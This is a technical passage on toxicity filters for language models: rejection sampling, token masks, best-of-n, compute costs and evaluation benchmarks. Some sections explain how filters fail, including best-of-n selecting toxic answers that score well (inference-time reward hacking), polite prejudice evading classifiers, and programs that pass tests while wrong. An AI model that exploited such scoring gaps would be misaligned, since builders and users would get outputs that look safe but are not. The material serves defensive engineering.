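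There is little evidence on which of these fallbacks users prefer. A refusal or canned reply is the natural last resort, because neither depends on the classifier being right.

### LaMDA: filtering first, then ranking

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, combined a threshold with a form of best-of-n. Thoppilan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The model generates several candidate replies.
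2. The same model estimates how likely each reply is to be safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. The system discards replies whose safety score is below a threshold.
4. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and releases the top one.

Scoring took little compute because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply, and needed only a few more tokens for each rating. The design also avoids the drift towards the blandest answer, because it uses the safety score only to determine which replies are eligible, then chooses among them by quality.

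To train the safety scores, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some of them deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies. Other workers judged the replies against a list of safety objectives that covered harmful suggestions and unfair bias as well as toxicity. On 1,458 turns from deliberately provocative conversations, the largest model's share of safe replies rose from 88% to 94.6%. On a separate test, its share of sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8%. Making the model bigger did much less for safety. Before any of this training, the share of safe replies was 84.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version and 88% for the largest.

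The improvement can't all be attributed to the filter. The team also fine-tuned the model on 800,000 dialogue turns that the model itself had scored as safe and good, and they report only the combined effect.

LaMDA powered Bard, the chatbot Google announced in February 2023, according to the encyclopedia site EncycloReader. Bard's pipeline may have differed from the published one, which Thoppilan and colleagues call a "recipe" for eventual production versions.

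### Banned words and token masks

The crudest toxicity classifier is a list of banned words. A system that checks finished candidates against the list and redraws is doing rejection sampling, with the distribution and divergence given above. But developers often apply the list during generation, using a *token mask*. Ahmed and colleagues give the usual recipe:

1. Given the text so far, work out which next tokens would break the rule.
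2. Set the probabilities of those tokens to zero, scale up the others so that they add up to one, and draw a token.
3. Add the token to the text, update the state of the rule and repeat.

With a mask, the system never has to discard an answer, and no listed string can appear in the output. Guaranteeing this takes care because tokens don't line up with words. A model can often spell the same word with several different token sequences, and the mask has to block all of them. But blocking every token that could begin a banned word can also block harmless words that begin with the same token.

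*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared two solutions using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was given 194 Italian cards. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, 91.2% of the model's descriptions obeyed the rules. A fixed mask that blocked matching tokens in advance raised this to 98.5%. A second mask let the model finish each word, compared the word's stem with the list and, if it matched, went back and blocked that choice. This mask reached 96.4% and spared harmless words that the fixed mask would have blocked, but backtracking took extra computation. Nearly all the remaining failures under both masks were descriptions that used the target word, which wasn't on the list.

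Taboo players have to convey a meaning without the obvious words, and the masks didn't prevent that. Two language models, one of them Gemma itself, guessed the target about as often from the masked descriptions as from unrestricted ones, though they weren't good at it in either case. Insults can also avoid the obvious words, and *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) notes that people can express prejudice entirely in neutral words.

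In two studies, banning offensive words made toxic output only slightly less likely. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when it could not produce any word from a list of profanity and slurs. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 88% to 81% for toxic prompts, and from 48% to 43% for non-toxic ones. With Llama 3 8B, a newer model from Meta, Ahmed and colleagues found a drop from 14.3% to 12.5% across all prompts.

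In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, adding a word filter to another detoxification method lowered the toxic rate on especially difficult prompts from 44.7% to 8.0% at the strongest setting, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Perplexity probably rose because these prompts made swearwords so likely that the filter often had to block them, which forced the model into less natural wording.

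The choice of list matters too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces one widely used list to a search engine's autocomplete feature. The list includes the word "sex", which a search engine may have good reason not to suggest but a health chatbot would find hard to avoid.

### Why a mask distorts the answers

Suppose the base model begins half its answers to the toe prompt with "Universe, you absolute" and the other half with "Dear universe". The first opening leads to a banned word 99% of the time, and the second never does.

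Rejection sampling nearly eliminates the "Universe, you absolute" opening. Of 1,000 candidates, 500 begin this way and only 5 of those pass, while all 500 that begin with "Dear universe" pass. The "Universe, you absolute" opening therefore appears in 5 of 505 released answers, or about 1%.

A token mask leaves that opening in 50% of answers. Neither opening contains a banned word, so the mask has no effect until the model is about to write one. By then the model can no longer choose the other opening, and it has to finish with something it would have written only 1% of the time, which may be clumsy or may be an insult that isn't on the list.

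Both procedures guarantee that no banned word appears, but the mask changes the model's output distribution more, as measured by KL divergence from the original. Rejection sampling accepts 50.5% of candidates, so its divergence is −ln(0.505), or 0.68 nats. The mask makes the rare clean endings of the first opening 100 times as likely as they were, and they now account for half of all answers, so its divergence is 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.3 nats.

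Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the distortion matters for toxicity. Their method draws an ordinary sentence, considers variations on it that contain no banned word, and picks one using weights that bring the result close to the conditioned distribution. On toxic prompts, the probability that Llama 3 8B produced toxic text was 38.3% without restrictions, 32.4% with a mask and 28.0% with this correction. Perplexity was the same for the mask and the correction. Because both used the same word list, the difference suggests that the mask's distortion caused some of the remaining toxic answers.

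### Grammars and fixed menus

A grammar defines which strings are allowed instead of which are forbidden. It might permit only valid database queries. A parser checks the output against the grammar as the model writes it, and the mask removes every token that couldn't lead to an allowed string. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that this guarantees any completed output is in the permitted form, but not that the output will mean the right thing or that generation will end. For instance, a model can keep opening brackets and never close them.

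A grammar prevents toxicity only if it leaves no room for free text. A tool that can output only a category from a list and a number from 1 to 5 can't insult anyone unless the developer adds a "comments" field that accepts any sentence.

The tightest restriction is a fixed list of replies that people have approved in advance. If the list is short, the system can calculate the base model's probability for every reply, divide each by the total, and sample a reply using the resulting probabilities. This gives exactly the conditioned distribution without masking tokens or rejecting samples. It favours short replies, because each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one.

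Even an approved reply can be toxic in context. "I completely agree" is harmless on its own but not as a response to a racist remark. A menu of approved replies therefore needs a check that takes the conversation as input, and a classifier needs that input too. A menu also limits the system to subjects its designers anticipated, which may suit a booking assistant but not a general chatbot.

### Correcting the distortion

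To remove a mask's distortion, the system would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the base model, continuing from that token, would produce an answer that satisfies the constraint. Calculating that chance exactly would mean considering every possible continuation. Recent work has tried to avoid this calculation, mostly for constraints written as grammars.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection sampling more efficient without changing its distribution. The method, CARS, draws candidates from the base model and uses the grammar to identify prefixes that can't lead to an allowed output. It excludes these from later draws, including forbidden prefixes that branch off from the candidate at earlier steps. In one small example, a single failed draw rules out 63% of the base model's probability, compared with 9% if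 only the point where the draw failed were recorded.

In a test of CARS, Llama 3.1 8B had to turn 1,034 questions into database queries. Accuracy is the share of queries that returned the right result.

| Method | Draws per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Plain rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 10.00 | 56.9% |
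| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling | 10.00 | 56.7% |

The last two methods, from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), only approximate the conditioned distribution. Their differences from the exact methods are within the margin of error, but the mask does worse by about five percentage points, which is outside it.

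CARS would help less with toxicity. Parys and colleagues say that it works poorly when failures don't share an opening, and an answer can turn abusive at almost any point. A classifier that scores only finished answers also can't establish that every answer with a given opening will fail, so CARS could exclude only the exact answers it had already rejected, which the model was unlikely to repeat.

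Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, keep the mask and learn an approximate correction. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unrestricted outputs, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. When they multiplied the mask's probabilities by these predictions, the KL divergence from the conditioned distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of the mask's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Toxicity has no parser, so a value function has to learn to predict from the text itself whether an output will pass the filter.

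For a list of banned words, a builder can often avoid the mask's distortion by checking finished answers and redrawing any that fail. In the example with two openings, this takes about two draws per answer and gives the same guarantee as the mask. Masks are more useful when the base model hardly ever produces an allowed output. In one of Parys and colleagues' tests, which required a particular kind of XML file, plain rejection sampling produced fewer than 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts.

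## Counting the compute, and when more candidates stop helping

Fewer than 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts means more than 20 attempts per valid file. The compute a toxicity filter needs per accepted output likewise depends mostly on the acceptance rate.

### How many draws an answer takes

Let D be the average number of draws that a prompt with acceptance rate a needs. The first draw always happens. With probability 1 − a it fails and leaves the system where it started, so D = 1 + (1 − a) × D. Solving for D gives

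D = 1/a.

The builder also has to choose a sampling budget. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − a)ⁿ, so keeping it below d takes a budget of

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − a),

rounded up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, give both formulas for language models that plan routes and schedules, where a candidate fails if it breaks a rule such as a vehicle's maximum load. The table uses d = 0.001.

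| Acceptance rate | Average draws | Budget for a 0.1% chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 688 |

A large budget adds little to the average number of draws, because the system seldom uses it up. With an acceptance rate of 0.01 and a budget of 688 draws, the system averages 99.9, whereas best-of-n always draws all n candidates.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL divergence. Rejection sampling with acceptance rate a has a divergence of ln(1/a), so a shift of 10 nats takes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 draws on average. Best-of-n needs at least about 60,000 candidates for the same shift, according to the upper bound on its divergence that Beirami and colleagues proved. Toxicity filters usually need far smaller shifts. The toe prompt's acceptance rate of 78% corresponds to 0.25 nats. But using best-of-n to improve answers in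 general may take thousands of candidates. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that competing with the best training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000.

### A few prompts can use most of the compute

Suppose that 99% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.95 and the other 1% have a rate of 0.005. The easy prompts need 1.05 draws on average and the hard ones need 200, so the mean per prompt is 0.99 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 200, or about 3.04 draws. The hard prompts use about two thirds of the compute. A builder who averaged the acceptance rates would get 0.94 and expect only 1.06 draws per prompt.

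A small trial can miss the problem. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no hard prompt, in which case the measured mean will be about 1.05. Such uneven difficulty occurs in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found many problems that the model could solve but rarely did.

Capping the number of draws removes most of the extra cost, but more of the hard prompts then get the fallback.

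| Sampling budget | Average draws | Prompts that get the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.61% |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0.90% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.98% |

Capping the number of draws at four, rather than leaving it unlimited, cuts the compute by almost two thirds and leaves fewer than one prompt in a hundred without an answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on which prompts go unanswered. If they are mostly requests for abuse, a refusal is probably the right response anyway. But if they are ordinary questions about a group whose name the classifier treats as toxic, the cap denies users an answer.

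### Long answers

An answer fails if any part of it is toxic, so longer answers fail more often. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer toxic, an answer of L tokens passes with probability 0.999ᴸ. The table shows how many tokens the system generates per released answer, both when it finishes every candidate and when it stops a candidate at the token that makes it toxic.

| Answer length | Acceptance rate | Tokens if every candidate is finished | Tokens if spoiled candidates stop at once |
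|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 111 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2,720 | 1,720 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 744,000 | 148,000 |

An answer 50 times as long takes about 6,700 times as many tokens if the system finishes every candidate. Real answers probably do better than this, because toxic passages tend to cluster and an answer that starts mildly usually stays mild. Still, a builder shouldn't estimate the cost of filtering essays from a test on 20-token continuations. (Choosing among candidates block by block avoids most of this growth, and in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) such a method beat best-of-n on harmlessness with the same budget of 30.)

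### Waiting time and classifier calls

Drawing candidates one after another keeps total compute low but makes the user wait. Drawing them in parallel shortens the wait, but the system then pays for candidates it didn't need. If it draws k at a time until at least one passes, it needs 1/(1 − (1 − a)ᵏ) rounds on average, with k draws in each. For an acceptance rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Candidates per round | Average rounds | Average draws |
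|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| 66 | 1.0 | 66.1 |

Generating five candidates at a time looks like a good compromise here, since it cuts the wait by three quarters and uses 22% more compute. If several candidates in a round pass, the system should pick one by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the lowest-numbered one, because releasing whichever finishes first would favour short answers.

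Drawing candidates in parallel also takes memory. Sun and colleagues could fit at most 120 candidates at once on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Drawing 480 on the same processor would take four batches and four times as long. Whether the system draws candidates in parallel or one at a time, the user can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the filter has to score the whole text before releasing any of it.

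Each draw also needs a classifier call. If generating a candidate takes g seconds and scoring it takes s, each released answer takes (g + s)/a seconds of processing. In the speed test by Zaratiana and colleagues, a small encoder took around 0.05 seconds per text and an 8-billion-parameter guard took around 0.45. If g is two seconds, each draw takes about 20% longer with the larger guard than with the small encoder.

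The guard can still take less time overall if it raises fewer false alarms. On a prompt with almost no toxic candidates, an encoder that passes 70% of harmless answers takes 2.05/0.7, or 2.9 seconds per released answer, while a guard that passes 95% takes 2.45/0.95, or 2.6 seconds. When answers are short, g is small and the classifier's own speed matters more.

### Abandoning weak candidates early

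Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, makes best-of-n cheaper without any new training. It uses a reward model, which gives better answers higher scores. (A toxicity classifier can serve as one if the builder reverses its score.) The steps are:

1. Start far more candidates than the processor has memory to finish, for example 5,000.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished answers.
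3. Abandon the lowest-scoring share, for example half, and continue the others.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then release the one with the highest score.

This works because a candidate takes up more memory as it grows. Ordinary best-of-n leaves much of the memory empty at the start, and speculative rejection fills it with extra candidates.

The method also relies on early scores to predict final ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to break into someone's bank account. One candidate began by refusing, and another began by explaining how hackers usually start. The two candidates scored 2.92 and −1.88 part-way through, and 8.19 and −0.50 when finished. In a test with 1,000 candidates for one prompt, abandoning every candidate that scored lower than the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the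 result. A real system can't identify the eventual winner in advance, so it abandons a fixed share of candidates and sometimes loses the best one.

With Llama 3 8B on a single H100, speculative rejection reached scores that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 H100s to match in similar time. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, compared both speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. The gain was smaller for the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to abandon candidates. Part of the speed-up may come from better software, because Sun and colleagues ran their method on their own inference system but ran best-of-n on a standard library that they say was inefficient for one of the models.

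A toxicity filter has less to gain from early abandonment, because it rarely needs thousands of candidates. On the toe prompt, rejection sampling averages 1.3 draws. Early abandonment could help more with long answers, if the filter scored each candidate during generation and dropped it once the score exceeded the threshold. That could reduce the 744,000 tokens in the earlier example towards 148,000. But checking a 5,000-token answer every 100 tokens takes up to 50 classifier calls, and a clean opening is weak evidence that no insult will follow. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the final score from an unfinished answer would work better here than a reward model trained on complete answers.

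### Deciding when to stop drawing

Instead of abandoning candidates, a system can draw fewer of them. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize. Here each draw costs c and a candidate's score v is the prize. The best rule is to stop once the highest score so far reaches a level τ at which the average gain from one more draw equals its cost:

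average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

For a filter, a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. The equation becomes a × (1 − τ) = c, so τ = 1 − c/a. If a is greater than c, τ lies between 0 and 1, and the system should keep drawing until a candidate passes. If a is smaller than c, even the first draw gains less than c on average, so the system should return the fallback immediately. Rejection sampling is therefore the best stopping rule for a pass/fail score, and the builder only has to decide when to give up.

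The value of a is unknown in advance, but each failure is evidence that it is low. In the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts, three failures in a row raise the chance that the prompt is hard from 1% to nearly 99%. The chance that the next draw passes is then 1.7%, and after a fourth failure it is 0.6%. If a pass is worth 100 draws, so c is 0.01, the system should stop drawing after the fourth failure.

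Stopping rules are more useful for best-of-n, where a higher score is always worth something. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper end of a prompt's score distribution from the candidates drawn so far and stop when another draw no longer looks worth the compute. In one version, the builder sets a target quality instead of a weight for compute. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, this version needed 15% to 35% fewer candidates than best-of-n for the same quality. The savings were largest for the strictest targets.

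*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) saves more compute but loses some quality. It assumes that a prompt's scores follow a bell curve, draws three candidates to estimate the mean and spread, and updates the estimate after each further draw, up to a maximum of 32 draws. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 6.5 draws and 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32. On chat prompts, it averaged 7.8 draws and won 33.5% of comparisons, compared with 36.0% for best-of-32. With the weaker Llama 3.2 3B, it needed about 16 draws on maths problems. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that drawing candidates one at a time also adds waiting time, though small batches reduce it.

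Neither method would save much compute in a toxicity filter. BEACON starts with three draws, and rejection sampling finishes after one on most prompts. Toxicity scores also often cluster near 0 and 1, so they don't fit a bell curve.

Builders who process many prompts at once can also shift compute from some prompts to others. *AdaBoN* (2025) describes a method that draws a few candidates for every prompt, then uses their scores to decide how to divide the rest of a fixed budget among the prompts. This suits offline work, such as producing training data, better than live chat.

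If an outside provider runs the sampling, the customer may also want to check how many draws were necessary. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) offers an audit for methods that take a vote among several answers. An audit for best-of-n with a stopping threshold is still an open problem, because it would have to examine the size and order of the scores as well as which ones passed.

### When the best score belongs to a bad answer

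Generating more candidates takes more compute, and with best-of-n it can also make the answers worse. Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's candidates are toxic but get the best possible score from the classifier, as might happen when they express contempt for an ethnic group in polite words. Best-of-n releases one of them whenever the n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

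| Method | Released answers that are toxic |
|---|---|
| One candidate, no filter | 0.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Threshold filter that passes 95% of harmless candidates | 0.11% |

The threshold filter misses these candidates too, but it doesn't prefer them to the harmless ones that also pass.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n answers either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Typically it rises to a peak and then falls, even though the scores keep improving. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, locates the peak using candidates that have both a classifier score and a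 measure of true quality. The classifier's scores alone aren't enough to find it, so for toxicity the builder has to pay people to rate a sample.

Researchers have both proved that the decline can happen and measured it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives formulas for true quality as a function of KL divergence, and reports that best-of-n both improves and over-optimises at smaller divergences than reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of data used to train the reward model as a variable. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judgement and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for another way of shifting the model towards high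 scores.

### Base-model coverage

How much damage a classifier's errors do depends on *base-model coverage*, which is how much probability the base model already gives to the answers the builder wants. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it with a coefficient. If p is the base model's distribution and q is the distribution the builder would like to release, then

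C = the average of q(y | x) / p(y | x) over answers y drawn from q.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. For an exact filter, the ratio is always 1/a, so C = 1/a, which is also the average number of draws.

The filter also magnifies the classifier's mistakes by the coefficient C, because the residual toxicity is C times the share of all candidates that are toxic and pass. In the last example, the filter accepted about 95% of candidates, so the toxic ones with perfect scores, 0.1% of all candidates, were barely more common after filtering. On a prompt where the filter accepts only 0.5%, the same 0.1% would make up a fifth of what passes.

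Huang and colleagues prove that no method can escape this problem completely. They measure *regret*, the gap in average true quality between the answers a builder would like to release and those the system actually releases. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model's scores over the base model's candidates. For any method that only draws and scores candidates, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a worst case in which the regret is at least

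¼ × √(C × ε²).

If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and scores are typically off by 0.1, then ε² is 0.01. The bound is 0.1 for a coefficient of 16 and 0.25 for a coefficient of 100. Only a more accurate classifier or a base model that already produces more of the desired answers would lower the bound, so adding compute doesn't help.

For best-of-n, they prove an upper limit on regret with two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are

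C/n + √(n × ε²).

As n grows, the first part falls because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one, but the second part rises because the set is also more likely to include a bad one with an undeservedly high score. Even at the best n, which balances the two, the worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound is proportional to ε. For an ε of 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, before constants.

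Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The builder chooses β, and the system sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Accept candidates at random with probability proportional to their weight, and release the first one accepted.

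With scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1/β + 1. If β is 0.1, a candidate can become at most about 11 times as likely as it was in the base model, however large n is. The toxic candidates in the example could rise from 0.1% of answers to at most about 1.1%, instead of 63%. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β this method matches their lower bound up to a constant, and that the guarantee still holds if n is raised further.

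In experiments, the benefit depended on the quality of the reward model. Phi-3-Mini answered school maths problems, and each method could use up to 8,192 candidates. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unfiltered model, while the pessimistic method changed it by a statistically insignificant 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were also too small to be significant, even though the comparison favoured the pessimistic method by using its best β and an untuned n for best-of-n.

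### A more favourable result for best-of-n

Adam Block, who co-wrote that work, has since published a more favourable analysis. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that true quality seldom has a meaningful numerical value, because people usually judge answers by comparing them in pairs. They therefore measure a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons its answers win against the base model's, and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair.

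By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that only draws and scores candidates, up to a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic method can be worse than Sriraman and Block's alternative by an arbitrarily large factor. The two papers measure success differently, so their results don't contradict each other. Sriraman and Block also agree that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large.

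Their remedy is to draw N candidates and release a random one from the best N/M, where the builder chooses M. As N grows, the distribution of released answers approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on scoring in the top 1/M, which is what a threshold filter with an acceptance rate of 1/M produces. With M at 10, the toxic candidates from the example would make up about 1% of released answers, and drawing more candidates wouldn't raise that share.

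For toxicity, a fixed threshold has an advantage over keeping a fixed share of candidates. Keeping only the top tenth discards 90% of candidates even when all of them are harmless, while a fixed threshold would keep nearly all of them, so it uses less compute and magnifies errors less. Win rate is also a poor measure of rare harm. If toxic answers rise from 0.1% to 1% of the output, the win rate falls by less than one percentage point, even though users see ten times as many toxic answers. The analysis by Huang and colleagues is more relevant to a builder mainly concerned with those few answers, because it allows a toxic answer to be scored as much worse than a dull one.

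### When a free draw isn't worth taking

A system that resamples until an output passes a threshold filter can also draw too many times. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models retry programming tasks until a program passed a set of tests, then used stricter tests to find programs that had passed despite being wrong. Weaker models produced more such programs, so some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited retries.

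They then gave each wrong program a penalty of up to eight times the value of a right one, with no penalty for compute. The best maximum number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero, because, as described in Redwood's plan, a candidate that passes after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a toxicity filter. Suppose a toxic answer does w times as much harm as a harmless answer does good, both compared with returning the fallback. Releasing a passing candidate is then worthwhile only if the odds that it is toxic are below 1/w. At its stricter threshold, Iris Content Guard divides the odds by 36. If w is 10, the system should return the fallback whenever the odds before filtering are above 3.6, which means that more than 78% of the prompt's candidates are toxic.

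At that point the acceptance rate is still about 22%, so it takes only four or five draws on average to get a passing candidate. If w is 1, the limit comes at about 20 draws. With this classifier, a builder who cares much about avoiding toxic answers should give up on a prompt long before sampling uses much compute.

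## Checking what the filter achieved and what else it removed

The calculations so far treat the classifier's error rates as known. Once a filter is running, its builder has to find out how people rate the toxicity of the released answers and which harmless answers the filter blocks. Most standard tests measure only toxicity.

### Counting toxic continuations

Much of the published work on detoxification uses the prompts and measures from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The paper took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of Perspective scores, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, is the prompt, and the model continues it for up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic, with scores of at least 0.5.

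The tester draws 25 continuations for each prompt, scores them all and reports two figures:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- *Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures describe the most toxic of 25 samples, so they depend on the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

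A user who sees only one answer faces a lower risk, but the published figures don't show how much lower. If every continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A reported value of 44% could mean that 2.3% of continuations are toxic, spread evenly over the prompts, or that 44% of prompts produce only toxic continuations and the rest produce none. A builder should therefore also report residual toxicity, measured on single released answers.

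Perspective's scores are less reliable for generated text than for text written by people. When three of the benchmark's creators judged 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective on 88%. On 100 continuations by GPT-2, they agreed on 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The retraining of Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues describe also cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%, so results from before and after it aren't comparable.

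### Tests for chat models

A chat model given half a sentence from a web page may refuse or ask what the user wants. A refusal scores close to zero for toxicity, so a system that refused everything would get nearly perfect results on both measures. Testers therefore also need to measure how often the system refuses harmless requests and rate the quality of its answers.

Instruction tuning has lowered toxicity without eliminating it. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), models without instruction tuning often gave toxic responses to toxic prompts, and instruction-tuned versions of the same models did so much less often. But *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four small instruction-tuned models gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

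*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) adapts the old benchmark by pairing 1,200 of its toxic prompts with three kinds of instruction, which tell the model to continue the text, to be toxic, or to avoid toxicity even if the user asks for it. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) searched for new prompts instead. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, they had a second language model repeatedly rephrase ordinary-sounding questions, which drew out more toxic responses than fixed sets of prompts did.

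The large developers now mostly test whether a model handles whole requests properly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, using both harmful requests and sensitive but harmless ones in each area. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Because both rates are published, readers can see that the instructions prevented about nine in ten of the bad responses but led the model to refuse about one harmless request in 300.

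OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations based on real use, because recent models had all scored too well on the company's earlier tests to be distinguished. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Some of these tests still leave little room for improvement. The scores that OpenAI published in August 2026 for six model versions ranged from 0.965 to 1 for hate, compared with 0.604 to 0.865 for gore.

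These tests cover many harms besides toxicity, and both companies ran them without the safeguards used in deployment. A builder can copy the paired design but should run it twice, once on the base model alone and once on the complete system with its filter and fallback. The older benchmark is still useful for a system that continues text, such as an autocomplete tool, if people or a current classifier score its outputs.

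### Filtering the training data and the output

The most thorough study of a toxicity filter's side effects is still Welbl and colleagues' 2021 paper. Their output filter, applied to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, made toxic continuations less frequent and lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.72 to 0.42 on toxic prompts and from 0.47 to 0.25 on non-toxic ones.

The filter's classifier and Perspective, which did the grading, weren't fully independent, because Jigsaw developed Perspective and also produced the labels for the public comments used to train the classifier.

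Welbl and colleagues also trained three models on web text after removing every document above a certain Perspective score. The table shows the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts, with and without the output filter. The last column shows each model's accuracy without the filter on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's final word.

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Without output filter | With output filter | LAMBADA accuracy |
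|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 31% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 16% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 13% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 8% | 34.9% |

The mildest data filter seems to offer the best trade-off. Combined with the output filter, it halved the probability of toxicity from 31% to 16% and lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points. The strictest data filter halved the probability again but lowered the score by another 13.6 points. The resulting model did worse on LAMBADA than an ordinary model less than a third of its size, which scored 41.9%.

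Continuations of 20 tokens can mislead a classifier because they may stop mid-word, leaving "ass" at the end. When the team allowed up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, the output filter gave similar results, reducing toxicity from 86% to 29% on toxic prompts and from 37% to 2% on non-toxic ones.

### False alarms among the highest scores

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each of eight systems. At least three people rated each continuation, judging only what it added to the prompt. For example, praise for a nation's folk songs counted as harmless even if the prompt had insulted that nation.

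The methods lowered average human toxicity ratings roughly in step with average Perspective scores. The raters also found the filtered model's text as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's, to within about one percentage point.

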